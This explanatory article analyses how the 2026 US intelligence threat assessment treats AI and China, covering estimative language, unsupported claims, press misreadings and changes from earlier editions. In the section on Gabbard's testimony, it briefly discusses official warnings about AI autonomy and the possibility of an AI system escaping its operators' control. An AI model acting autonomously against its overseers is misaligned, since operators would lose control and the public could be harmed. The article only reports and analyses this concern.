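# The 2026 US Annual Threat Assessment on artificial intelligence and China

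## What the Annual Threat Assessment is and how to read it

The Annual Threat Assessment is a yearly unclassified report in which US intelligence agencies tell Congress and the public what they consider the main threats to the country. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies, published the 2026 edition on 18 March 2026. Most of its thirty-odd pages cover drug trafficking, terrorism, missiles, wars and the regions of the world. About one page covers artificial intelligence. The agencies call AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and say that China is the most capable US competitor and aims to take the lead by 2030. They make these claims briefly and give no evidence for them, so how much weight the claims deserve depends a good deal on who wrote them and under what rules.

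### Who writes it, and why

The "intelligence community" consists of 18 organisations. ODNI's *Members of the IC* lists two independent agencies, ODNI itself and the CIA. Nine organisations belong to the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The remaining seven are part of other departments and agencies.

The National Intelligence Council, part of ODNI, prepares the assessment. The council dates from 1979, according to ODNI's *Who We Are*, and its National Intelligence Officers, each an expert on a region or subject, coordinate the assessments of the whole intelligence community. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council* (2011) explains that the council's members are senior analysts and outside experts whom the director appoints and may dismiss, and that its products present the community's collective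 judgement. ODNI writes in the foreword to the 2026 edition that the council worked with every agency in the community and with the wider government. The assessment is therefore negotiated by people who answer to a political appointee, the director.

In March 2026 that appointee was Tulsi Gabbard. She left in June, Bill Pulte served as acting director, and Jay Clayton took over in August, according to a New York Times report recounted in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026).

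Congress made the assessment a legal duty in December 2020, in Section 617 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's text of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020). By the first Monday in February each year, the Director of National Intelligence, in coordination with the heads of the intelligence agencies, must send a report on worldwide threats to the intelligence and armed services committees of both houses. The report must be unclassified, but the director may add a classified annex only to protect intelligence sources and methods. If the committees ask, the director must also testify about the report in an open hearing, and a closed hearing may follow immediately to cover anything that cannot be discussed in public.

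ODNI does not keep strictly to the date. The 2026 report was due on 2 February, the first Monday of the month, but appeared more than six weeks later. The first edition under the new law, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2021), came out on 9 April. The 2027 edition is due on 1 February.

### The 2026 edition

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) is based on information available up to 14 March, according to its introduction. That includes the first two weeks of the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February, but no AI developments from later in the year. The report covers threats "primarily during the next year", though a few statements look further ahead. One projects the number of missiles able to hit the United States in 2035, and the sentence about China's ambition in AI extends to 2030.

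Gabbard presented the report to the Senate Intelligence Committee on the day of its release. The committee's notice, *Open Hearing* (2026), lists her with the directors of the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency and the acting head of the NSA. A House hearing followed on 19 March. According to Newsday, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, complained that the public hears from these officials in such a setting only once a year and that it had heard little this time.

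Quotations from "the assessment" may come from any of four texts: the report, Gabbard's prepared remarks, her spoken statement in the Senate, and her spoken statement in the House. It helps to check which one is being quoted, because they sometimes differ. Her prepared remarks said that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its uranium enrichment since the American bombing of 2025, but she told the senators that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage. When Warner asked about the difference, she said she had skipped some portions because time was running long. He accused her of leaving out what contradicted the president. Defense One's *DNI's threat assessment omits foreign election interference* (2026) reports the exchange.

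### Words of probability

Intelligence analysts rarely know for certain what a foreign government will do, and they use a set vocabulary, called estimative language, to say how sure they are. *Words of Estimative Probability*, by the CIA analyst Sherman Kent (1964), is the classic account. It describes an officer who briefs his superiors on aerial photographs and makes three statements: there is a new airfield at a certain place, with a 10,000-foot runway; it is "almost certainly" a military airfield; and the terrain would let the country easily lengthen the runways.

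The officer can state as fact that the airfield exists, because the photographs show it. Its military purpose is an inference, and the words "almost certainly" show that the case is, as *Words of Estimative Probability* puts it, "a 90-percenter, not a 100". There is hardly any evidence on whether the runways will be extended. The foreign government may not have decided yet, so the answer may be unknowable. An analyst who still wants to make a judgment can write "possible", which commits him to very little, or "probably", which commits him to a degree of likelihood.

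Kent wanted numbers behind such words. The agencies now have them, in Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) and since amended in minor respects. An analyst who expresses a likelihood must choose from one of two parallel sets of terms:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
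| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable, probably | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain(ly) | nearly certain | 95–99% |

"Likely" is weaker here than many readers would guess. On the analysts' own scale, an event they call likely may have a 45 per cent chance of not happening.

An analyst's confidence in a judgment is separate from the likelihood of the event. Confidence depends on how much material there is, how good it is, and how well the analyst understands the subject. An analyst with excellent sources may have high confidence that a coup has an even chance of success. Another may think the coup very likely based on a single doubtful informant, and should then report low confidence. Because readers easily confuse the two, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a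 degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

Analysts do not always keep strictly to the scale. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the framework; analysts write "likely" because it reads better than a percentage. The directive also strongly discourages mixing the two sets of terms, and requires a disclaimer from anyone who does. The 2026 report mixes them in a single sentence on missile defence, where the agencies write that Chinese officials "probably" fear the American programme and that this is "likely" shaping Beijing's diplomacy. Neither the introduction nor the foreword has the disclaimer or a key to the terms. The percentages are therefore a fair guide to what the words ought to mean, but they are not reliable to the nearest ten points.

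Many sentences in the report have no such word. According to Kent, a flat statement means that the writer regards the matter as fact. Directive 203 also requires analysts to distinguish the information they have from their assumptions and judgements, and the phrase "the IC assesses" (IC being the intelligence community) often marks a judgement. Where a sentence has neither signal, the agencies are presenting something as known, but they don't say how they know it or how sure they are.

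The page on AI uses none of the likelihood terms in the table. Some of its sentences are unqualified forecasts, such as the forecast that AI's impact on all industries "will increase during the coming years". Others say that AI "has the potential" to do something, which means the same as Kent's "possible".

### One sentence, read closely

In a single sentence, the agencies call China "the most capable competitor" in AI and say that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". They give no probability or reason for either claim. Three pages later, they forecast that foreign cyber actors "almost certainly will continue malicious cyber activities", which means a probability of 95 to 99 per cent, and they give a reason, which is that these operations bring the actors intelligence and money.

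Its first half ranks China in AI, but the agencies do not choose a measure for the ranking. China might place differently on the quality of its best models, its supply of chips, its number of trained people, or the spread of AI through its economy. The agencies later mention China's talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships, but they describe these as means by which China spreads the use of AI.

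The second half is about an intention, but the wording doesn't show whether China's government announced the goal or analysts inferred it from behaviour or secret reporting. An announced goal is a matter of record and needs no "probably", while Directive 203 would have analysts mark an inferred one as a judgement. The sentence gives no estimate of whether China will succeed, so citing it as an official prediction that China will lead by 2030 is a misreading. As with Kent's runway, nobody can know the answer yet, and an analyst willing to give an estimate would have to write "likely" or "unlikely".

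Gabbard's testimony supports this in a small way. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), which contains her prepared remarks, states the claim as fact, as the report does. In the Senate, according to the transcript *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she introduced the ranking with "The IC assesses" and did not mention 2030. In the House a day later, according to *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she included the date and applied "The IC assesses" to the whole claim. She therefore presented as an assessment what the report states as fact, though, like the report, she gave no probability. The missing date in the Senate probably means little, since she included it the next day.

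### What a public assessment leaves out

The largest gap is in the evidence. Directive 203 requires analysts to identify their sources and describe their quality. A public text cannot do this for secret sources, but it can for open ones. Elsewhere in the assessment, the agencies cite customs figures on migration and a count of armed conflicts by a research institute in Oslo. They cite no sources on AI, although much of the information on the subject is public.

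In the foreword, ODNI offers policymakers additional information "in a classified setting". At the Senate hearing, a senator asked the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, whether Russia and China were giving Iran the intelligence help it had requested. Ratcliffe replied that he knew the answer and would give it in closed session. The agencies can therefore hold much more evidence for a judgement than they publish, but they do not necessarily hold strong secret evidence for every judgement that the public text leaves unsupported.

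Disagreement between agencies is also hard to see. National Intelligence Estimates, the National Intelligence Council's formal papers on single questions, include the views of agencies that dissent. The assessment's AI page records no dissent, and a reader cannot tell whether all 18 organisations agreed or the drafters found wording that none of them objected to.

Under Directive 203, analysts must not let a preference for a particular policy influence their judgements, and the AI page accordingly recommends no law, budget or export rule. The report does not separate analysis from advocacy as cleanly as the directive does, though. The agencies write that it is "essential" for humans to keep control of the machines, which is a view about what ought to happen, and in the foreword they credit President Trump by name with success at the Mexican border. An outside critic, Curlee (2026), argues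 in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and the withdrawal of security clearances are teaching analysts to keep silent. That charge is about the agencies in general and is not evidence that anyone altered the AI page, but it is a reason not to take the words "independent" and "unvarnished" in the introduction on trust.

The order of topics is weak evidence of what analysts fear most. Gabbard told both committees that the assessment follows the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy, with threats to the homeland first and global risks after them. AI comes before nuclear and biological weapons, but this does not mean that analysts consider it the greater danger. The 2021 edition included a warning not to read the order of topics as a ranking, but the introduction to the 2026 edition does not.

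Omissions from the report need the same caution, because they may reflect a choice of priorities rather than a finding that a threat has gone. The Record's *US intelligence chief grilled on absence of election threats in security assessment* noted that foreign interference in American elections is missing from the report for the first time since 2017. Asked whether this meant that there was no such threat to the midterm elections, Gabbard replied that the report "matches the prioritization of threats". Warner said afterwards that he had seen no decline in foreign efforts.

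### Three terms from AI

The agencies define only one kind of AI, generative AI, which they describe as models that produce original content such as long texts, images, video and audio. These models also write computer code, which is why they matter for hacking.

Two further terms, "frontier model" and "AI agent", are common in the wider debate but do not appear on the report's AI page. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so the label moves to newer models within months. Countries are usually compared by their frontier models. An AI agent uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps, for example by running code or using websites, while a simple chatbot only returns an answer. The AI page's warning about the "risk of AI autonomy" applies most directly to agents.

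## What the 2026 report says about AI

*ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026) lists the assessment's three parts as homeland, technological challenges and "diverse threat vectors". The technology part is by far the shortest, at less than two pages, and covers both AI and quantum computing. In its introduction to both topics, ODNI writes that leadership in emerging technologies "is increasingly defining global power and influence". It adds that AI and quantum technology will bring new capabilities in the coming years, along with risks that require "serious analysis and mitigation from the outset".

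The AI passage has fifteen sentences, about 370 words. The agencies begin with the importance of AI and the advantage of leading in it, then discuss its uses in war and intelligence, then chips, and finally China.

### The passage, claim by claim

The table sorts the claims into facts, forecasts, value judgements and advice. A claim is listed as a fact if the agencies present it as true now or in the past and evidence could in principle confirm or refute it, so a listed fact may be wrong.

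| Subject | What the agencies write | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of AI | It is "a defining technology for the 21st century" | Value judgement |
| Generative AI | It has sparked global interest that "shows no signs of slowing" | Fact |
| Human control | It is "essential" that humans keep control of the machines and of how AI is used | Advice |
| American leadership | It gives the United States "first-mover advantage" | Fact (cause and effect) |
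| Other powers | Their progress is challenging US competitiveness and security advantages | Fact |
| Industry in general | AI's impact "will increase during the coming years" | Forecast |
| Recent wars | Armed forces have used AI to influence targeting and speed up decisions | Fact |
| Meaning of that use | It marks "a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare" | Value judgement |
| Weapons design, cyber operations, uncrewed vehicles | AI "has the potential" to contribute to all of them | Forecast (possibility only) |
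| Intelligence work | AI helps analysts make sense of very large datasets and find new ideas | Fact |
| Risk of autonomy | Careful engineering must reduce it before wide deployment | Advice |
| Advanced chips | The most advanced AI depends on them, and few regions develop and make them | Fact |
| Effect of the US lead | It drives other powers to build AI industries of their own | Fact (cause and effect) |
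| China's rank | It is "the most capable competitor" | Fact (no measure given) |
| China's aim | It wants to displace the United States as leader by 2030 | Fact (about an intention) |
| China's methods | It spreads the use of AI at home and abroad | Fact |

Ten of the sixteen claims are statements of fact and only two are forecasts. One forecast is that AI's impact will grow, which hardly anyone would dispute. The other is a list of things AI might do. Although the report is mainly about the coming year, readers cannot learn from this passage what the agencies expect AI to do to the United States by the spring of 2027.

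The agencies call AI "a" defining technology, which leaves room for others, most obviously quantum computing. They define AI as technology that allows machines to simulate human learning, comprehension, problem solving, creativity and autonomy. This definition lists autonomy as a capability, but further down the page the agencies describe it as the risk that engineers must reduce.

The advice on human control covers two problems. Control "of the machines" is a technical matter of whether a system does what its operators intend. Control of "how AI is used" concerns the operators, since a government could have perfect command of an AI system and still use it badly. The agencies do not say which problem worries them more, or who should solve either. Their second piece of advice, on engineering, is to reduce the risk of autonomy before military and intelligence uses are "broadly deployed". This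 comes rather late, since they have just written that armed forces already use AI in war, though how late depends on what "broadly" means, which they do not define.

A first-mover advantage is what a firm or country gains by entering a field before its rivals, such as customers who are reluctant to switch or technical standards that latecomers must follow. The agencies don't say what the American advantage in AI consists of. They write in the next sentence that the "robust progress" of other powers is already challenging it. If latecomers can catch up, being first may be worth less than the agencies suggest. Both claims can be true if the advantage is temporary, though readers would then want to know how long it will last.

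The claim about recent wars is the most concrete in the passage, but the agencies name no war, army or system, so readers can't check it from the report alone. The agencies also comment that AI's role in those wars marks a shift in the nature of warfare, but in the military section, on page 15, they write that the "fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged" and that combatants are likely to blend proven methods with new ones. These statements do not strictly contradict each other, because methods can change while principles stay the same. But quoting only the sentence on AI makes the agencies sound more certain of a revolution than they are.

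The passage is oddly weak on cyber operations. The agencies write that AI has the "potential" to influence them, although Gabbard told both committees about an August 2025 extortion operation in which the attackers had used an AI tool. The passage may also be weak on uncrewed vehicles. The agencies write on the AI page that AI has the potential to "increase the autonomy" of these vehicles, but on page 15 they describe the spread of "remotely operated or autonomous weapons systems" in Ukraine as having already happened. They do not say there how much of that autonomy comes from AI.

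The sentence on intelligence work is the only one about what the agencies themselves do. The agencies are well placed to know whether AI helps their analysts, but they have an interest in presenting their methods favourably, and they give no example of an insight that AI produced.

The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment says that developers could hardly train the largest models at their present speed and scale without advanced semiconductors, and that the ability to design and make such chips at home is a priority for the United States, China and other countries. It does not name the few regions that dominate the industry. Taiwan comes up only on page 22, where the agencies warn, without mentioning AI, that a conflict over the island may disrupt access to semiconductor technology.

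The agencies assume that the United States leads in AI. In the passage, they mention this lead only as the cause of other powers' efforts to build "competitive AI ecosystems of their own". They offer no evidence for this causal claim, and countries could have other reasons to build an AI industry, such as profit or a wish not to depend on foreign suppliers.

The passage ends with the claim that China is spreading the use of AI at home and abroad. This could be true even if China were far from taking the lead, because a country can be very good at using AI without building the best models.

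### Quantum computing

The passage on quantum computing is about two-thirds as long as the one on AI and has a similar structure. Quantum computers use qubits, which are like the bits in an ordinary computer but can encode far more information. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the encryption that now protects financial, medical and government data. ODNI writes that no country has yet built one, and it lists obstacles that range from the number of qubits to materials and software. The United States, China, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom are spending billions of dollars to overcome them and gain a "first-mover advantage". The term fits better here than in the AI passage because no country has yet reached the goal. The agencies are also more specific about quantum computing than about AI, since they explain how the harm would occur and admit that they do not know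 when. HSToday's *U.S. Intelligence Puts Quantum on Par with AI, Expands Threat Definition* describes quantum computing as "one of two defining technological challenges" in the assessment. That fairly describes the layout, although the agencies use the phrase "a defining technology" only for AI.

### AI in the rest of the report

Outside the technology section, ODNI mentions AI in three places:

- **Foreword, page 4.** AI and quantum computing "are expected to have a significant impact on national security". This is a forecast, but the agencies do not say who expects the impact or when.
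- **Military section, page 15.** Uncrewed systems will put real-time surveillance and targeting within reach of many militaries, particularly in combination with commercial imagery and "AI or machine learning systems". This is also a forecast. It differs from the AI passage in that the beneficiaries are "many militaries" and not just the leading powers.
- **China overview, page 21.** China will "likely" try to keep the United States dependent on it for goods such as critical minerals, while it speeds up efforts to reduce its own dependence in areas "such as semiconductors and AI". If "likely" covers the whole sentence, as the grammar suggests, this is the only statement about AI in the report with a word from the official probability scale.

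The sections on the dangers people most often associate with AI do not mention it. In the cyber section, on pages 16 and 17, the agencies write that ransomware groups are turning to "faster, high-volume attacks", but they don't discuss whether AI is a reason. In the section on weapons of mass destruction, they warn that advances in bioinformatics, synthetic biology and genomic editing could lead to new biological threats. The terrorism section covers online propaganda and the recruitment of teenagers through social media at length, but not AI-generated propaganda or the use of chatbots to plan attacks.

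The report does not judge whether AI makes it easier to build a biological weapon or plan a terrorist attack, so nobody can cite it for either side of those arguments. These omissions may simply have occurred because specialists in each subject drafted their own pages. They do not show that the agencies see no danger, and neither does the report's omission of election interference.

### What Gabbard told Congress

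The prepared testimony that Gabbard (2026) submitted to the Senate committee discusses AI more briefly than the report does and gives more weight to the dangers. Three of the five sentences in its passage on AI as a technology are about danger, compared with two of fifteen in the report. She left out chips, generative AI, the first-mover advantage and how AI helps analysts.

Gabbard's statement and the report differ most in their warnings about control. In all three versions of her statement, Gabbard spoke of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". The nearest equivalent in the report is "risk of AI autonomy", and the agencies do not say what an autonomous machine might do or to whom. Gabbard identified the victims but not whose machines she meant. She could have been describing an American system that escapes its operators' control or an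 enemy weapon that selects its own targets. She told both committees that she was presenting the intelligence community's assessment and not her personal opinion, so the warning has some official standing. But it is not in the text that the agencies negotiated, so it is safer to attribute it to her.

A stranger sentence appears only in the prepared Senate text, which ODNI also printed in its press release: "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S.", the large-scale use of AI "poses risks". The wording makes little sense, because "even if" suggests that a Chinese victory would be a reason to expect less risk, which an American intelligence chief can hardly have meant. The drafters may have left out a "not". With it, the sentence would mean that AI is risky even if the United States stays ahead, which is sensible and fits the surrounding sentences. Either way, the clause is not evidence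 that the agencies expect China to win.

Gabbard did not read the clause aloud. Her statement as delivered in the Senate has only the remark about large-scale use, and it changes the description of the risks to "serious risks". Her House statement has the same wording. The report uses "adoption at scale" to describe what China is doing to compete, whereas Gabbard used the phrase for a danger that does not depend on any one country.

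Gabbard and the agencies also drew different lessons from the use of AI in war. The agencies write of a shift in the nature of warfare, which could favour either side. Gabbard said the use of AI underscored "the risk and likely threats that could manifest on the battlefield". That phrase combines "likely" with "could", so readers can't tell how probable she thought the threats were. She was clearer about cyber operations, telling both committees that AI "will likely accelerate" the threats in that field and citing the August 2025 extortion as her example. The cyber section of the report contains neither the forecast nor the example.

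The transcript in Rev's *Senate Intelligence Hearing on 3/18/26* (2026) records no question to Gabbard about AI. Senator James Lankford asked the FBI director, Kash Patel, about foreign scammers who use AI to steal from American families, and incorrectly said that the threat assessment had mentioned the problem. The assessment refers to financial fraud by criminal organisations but does not connect it with AI. Ratcliffe, the CIA director, mentioned that his agency's collection of foreign intelligence had risen by 45 per cent "in areas like tech and AI". The agencies evidently have more material on the subject than they had a year earlier, but none of it is visible in the report.

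### How the press and think tanks read it

The report's list of "top concerns", on page 5, does not include AI, although two headlines put AI first: The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report* and The National Interest's *AI Is Top National Security Concern of 2026, Intelligence Community Says* (2026). The list names organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist ideology and terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. AI could arguably fall under competition between major powers, but it would then be only part of one of the six concerns. The list covers only threats to the American homeland, and the agencies give no worldwide ranking.

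According to The Defense Post, the agencies say adversaries are "weaponizing" AI to increase their military power, cyber capabilities and global influence. China is the only adversary the report names in connection with AI. The agencies write that China is spreading the technology and trying to depend less on the United States, but they do not accuse it of using AI in an attack. They also do not say who used AI in recent wars, so the users could include the United States and its allies.

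The National Interest also reports that the assessment highlights the danger of AI "for spreading false information", but the assessment contains no such warning. The agencies mention "realistic video and audio" only to explain what generative AI can produce. They list disinformation among Russia's tools on page 27 but do not link it to AI. The magazine's other claim, that AI could strengthen adversaries' military programmes, has more support, since the agencies write that AI may help design weapons.

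Many national security practitioners worry about AI-made falsehoods, so a reader who shares that worry might mistakenly assume that the assessment includes it. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed practitioners between April and July 2026. In its *AI and the Future of National Security*, respondents ranked adversaries' misuse of AI as the greatest AI threat to the country's security and automated disinformation as the second greatest.

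Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) is more careful, and its reporter noticed that disinformation was missing. The article calls AI a "major subtheme" and a "cross-cutting force" that shapes the threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups. The assessment supports this only for China. The agencies do not mention AI in their overviews of Russia, Iran and North Korea or in the section on terrorism. The page 15 forecast about "many militaries" is the closest to a general theme, but it names no country. Defense One also describes the advice on autonomy as a special warning about warfare, although the agencies apply it to intelligence work as well.

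The warmest praise for the technology section came from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Two of its cyber specialists, Montgomery and Yang (2026), write in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* that the section "rightly" treats AI and quantum computing as force multipliers for adversaries, technologies that make existing forces more effective. They also credit it with connecting both technologies to the defence of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The section only loosely matches this description. It does not contain the phrase "force multiplier" or the term "critical infrastructure", which the agencies use in the cyber section, where they do not discuss AI. The closest matches are a warning that quantum computers could expose financial, medical and government data and, on AI, only a remark about its potential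 in offensive and defensive cyber operations. Montgomery and Yang are more critical of the assessment as a whole, arguing that it underestimates America's adversaries and is too cautious about current cyber operations and the most likely crisis over Taiwan.

Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, keeps closer to the text when she describes AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as components of national power. The joint introduction to the technology section supports this, although she goes further by calling them the "primary" components. She also predicts that the assessment will put pressure on the government to reconsider cuts to its research budget, but the agencies make no recommendation about spending.

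Some commentators also confuse different years' editions. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites the 2026 assessment when describing China's approach to AI as coordinated and "national-level", but those words are not in the 2026 report. Defense One quotes a very similar phrase, "multifaceted, national-level strategy", from the 2025 edition.

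## What changed from the 2024 and 2025 editions

The 2025 edition's main judgement on China and AI includes the phrase "multifaceted, national-level strategy". For 2026, the agencies reworded that judgement, gave AI its own heading, and stopped discussing the use of AI for foreign propaganda, which they had described in both earlier editions.

### Where AI stands in each edition

In the February 2024 edition, ODNI treated AI as one of several "disruptive technologies". The section of that name, in the part on transnational issues, deals mostly with AI and biotechnology. The agencies wrote that AI was moving into "its industrial age" and warned of unintended consequences, including deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons. In the next section, on governments that pursue their critics abroad, they judged that governments were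 likely to use generative AI for this over the next several years. The chapters on China and Russia also mention AI.

ODNI arranged the 2025 edition by who poses the threat, starting with criminals and terrorists, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The edition has no general section on technology, so AI comes up under the country that uses it, in passages on Chinese and Russian technology and in one on Chinese influence abroad. The chapters on Iran and North Korea do not mention AI.

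The table sets both beside the 2026 edition.

| Subject | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of AI | Section on disruptive technology; chapters on China and Russia | Chapters on China and Russia | Own heading in the part on technology |
| China's ambition | To become a science and technology superpower; no date for AI | "Almost certainly" has a strategy to displace the US as the most influential AI power by 2030 | Aims to displace the US as AI leader by 2030 |
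| AI in war | Chinese research on missile guidance, target detection and autonomous systems | Russian use in operations and against drones; Chinese work on "intelligent weapons" | Unnamed forces have used it in recent conflicts |
| Influence operations | Chinese experiments with generative AI; Russian deepfakes | AI news anchors and planned use of language models (China); deepfakes (Russia) | Nothing |
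| Surveillance and repression | Chinese mass surveillance; generative AI likely to help governments pursue critics abroad | Chinese mass surveillance | Nothing |
| AI-made viruses and chemical weapons | Possible consequences of AI | Nothing | Nothing on either, though AI has the "potential" to influence cyber operations |
| Human control | Companies and governments struggle to set norms | Nothing | "Essential" |

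The 2026 edition gives technology its own part, which neither of the two previous editions did. In 2024, technology was one of ten headings in the part on transnational issues. Kozlowskyj, in her analysis for the think tank BISI, writes that the 2026 edition includes a dedicated section on technology "for the first time". This is incorrect as worded, because the 2024 edition already had a dedicated section on disruptive technology, about half of which covered AI.

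Small Wars Journal's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment (ODNI)* (2026), a short comparison of the three editions, describes AI as having risen from a supporting capability to a central driver of power and risk. The editions' layout supports this. The comparison is less reliable on other matters. It describes America's adversaries as aligning their capabilities and objectives, but ODNI writes in the 2026 edition that "adversary alignment" overstates how closely they cooperate.

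The 2026 edition ranks AI higher but gives less detail about how other countries use it. It omits the 2025 edition's statements that China was pursuing AI for smart cities, mass surveillance and health care, that Chinese firms led the world in voice and image recognition, and that Russia had used AI-enabled equipment against drones in Ukraine. The description of China's methods is also milder. The 2024 and 2025 editions listed intellectual property theft and cyber operations among the means by which China speeds up its technological development. The 2026 AI page lists only means that the United States also uses, such as talent and government funding.

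### From "almost certainly" to a plain statement

In 2025 the agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to displace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power by 2030". In 2026 they wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader" by 2030. The 2024 edition names AI among China's technological priorities but has no comparable statement and gives no date by which China hoped to lead in it.

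In the 2025 sentence, "almost certainly" expresses slight doubt about whether China had such a strategy, not about whether it would succeed. The 2026 assessment states China's aim without any such qualifier.

Analysts could have moved from "almost certainly" to a flat statement without any new sources, because claiming that China has an aim is a weaker claim than saying it has a strategy. A strategy requires a plan, and usually money and coordination, while an aim requires only the desire to lead. Any country with a strategy for taking the lead also has that aim, but a country can have the aim without the strategy, so the aim is at least as probable whatever the evidence.

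The change may also be stylistic. The 2026 AI page uses no likelihood terms, so the absence of one from this sentence may have nothing to do with China. And if analysts took the aim from published Chinese plans, they could have stated it without one in 2025 too.

The agencies kept both the aim and the date, so it is safe to infer that they have not retreated. The rewording does not reflect a change of government, since both editions appeared under President Trump and with Gabbard as director. Neither sentence supports a claim that the agencies have become more alarmed about China's chances, because they did not estimate those chances in either year.

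The change from "most influential AI power" to "global AI leader" is harder to interpret. Influence could mean that other countries adopt Chinese models and follow Chinese rules, and in 2025 the agencies mentioned China's efforts to win support abroad for its vision of AI governance. Leadership could mean the same thing, or it could mean having the best models or the largest industry. The newer phrase is vaguer, so it is harder to tell whether China is getting closer to the goal.

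### The missing passages on influence operations

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive campaign by a state or group to shape opinion in another country, for example with AI-made propaganda. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (October 2026) distinguishes influence from election interference, which is disrupting the vote or the count, for instance by hacking voter databases.

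The 2024 edition reported that China was "experimenting with generative AI" in its influence activity and that Russian operators "may use" the technology to reach Western audiences. The 2025 edition described actual use, reporting that in 2024 "pro-China online actors" tried to divide Americans over drugs, immigration and abortion. They used news anchors created with AI, and fake accounts on social media whose profile pictures also came from AI. The term "pro-China" leaves open whether the Chinese government directed these actors.

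The agencies also judged in 2025 that China's military "probably plans" to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to create fake news, imitate personas and carry out "information deception attacks". They expected China to use malign influence more regularly in the coming years, particularly as it adopted AI to improve its methods and avoid detection.

The agencies were firmer about Russia, stating as fact that it was using AI to make "highly-capable deepfakes". In the 2025 report, they listed the purposes of these fakes as misinformation, influence operations and spreading fear, although Defense One incorrectly wrote that the report did not describe the intent behind them. The agencies also forecast that Russia's influence activities would "almost certainly increase in sophistication and volume". They set no end date for this forecast and have not publicly withdrawn it.

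At the 2024 hearing on the assessment, officials spoke openly about the use of AI in propaganda and election interference, according to Defense One. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, said Russia was using AI tools in its influence efforts in Ukraine. William Burns, then CIA director, mentioned AI-generated videos that groups in the Arabian Peninsula hoped would inspire lone attackers over the war in Gaza. Brett Holmgren, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, expected generative AI to make election interference easier for states and groups with few resources.

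The 2026 edition drops AI propaganda along with the larger subject of "malign influence", so the omission is not a judgement about AI in particular. In both earlier editions, the chapters on China, Russia and Iran have passages on malign influence, whether or not it involves AI. The 2026 edition has no such passage for any country. It mentions propaganda a few times in passing, including Russian-backed campaigns against NATO and the European Union in the Balkans, but the agencies do not connect any of it with AI or American elections.

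Nobody asked Gabbard about AI at the Senate hearing in March 2026, so the hearing did not fill the gap. Kozlowskyj counts the gap as one of the report's two significant omissions and argues that it makes technological threats look less urgent than they are. The other omission she cites is that the agencies no longer name Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, the Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure and telephone networks that they named in 2025.

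### Why the agencies may have dropped the subject

Between the 2024 and 2026 editions, the US government closed most of the offices that worked on foreign influence:

- **FBI.** Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force in a memorandum of 5 February 2025.
- **State Department.** Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the department's office against foreign information manipulation in April 2025. It was the successor to the Global Engagement Center, whose legal mandate had run out in December 2024.
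- **ODNI.** In August 2025 Gabbard announced that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center. The centre had led the intelligence community's work against foreign influence during the 2024 election, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

According to *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), the administration argued that these programmes curtailed free speech. Its complaint was that officials who warned social media companies about foreign disinformation also led them to suppress Americans' opinions. In her memorandum, Bondi cited more pressing priorities and the danger of politically motivated prosecutions. Gabbard's office called its own centre redundant and planned to move its core functions to other parts of the government.

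These are reasons to change how the government responds to foreign propaganda, but none is a finding that the propaganda has stopped. The free-speech argument also applies poorly to a threat assessment, because describing Chinese news anchors doesn't involve asking companies to delete anything. Defenders of the omission could reply that when agencies label an opinion a foreign narrative, they discredit Americans who hold it for their own reasons. That objection has some merit, but agencies could address it with careful wording.

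The closures cannot be the whole explanation. The FBI's task force was already gone when the agencies finished the 2025 edition in March of that year, yet that edition covers influence operations at length. The closure of ODNI's centre between the 2025 and 2026 editions is a more likely cause, because ODNI publishes the assessment and presumably drew on the centre's specialists. But the agencies could still assess the subject without the centre, as they did in October 2026, when they sent Congress a classified assessment of foreign efforts to influence the midterm elections.

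Gabbard said the 2026 report followed the administration's priorities, which put threats to the homeland first. In the foreword, ODNI similarly advises caution about thinking that "every problem in the world directly threatens us". This could justify leaving out Russian deepfakes in Ukraine, but it is a poor reason for leaving out campaigns aimed at voters in the United States. The emphasis was not entirely new. The 2025 edition already began with drug cartels and terrorists, and it dropped the 2024 edition's warning not to read the order of topics as a ranking.

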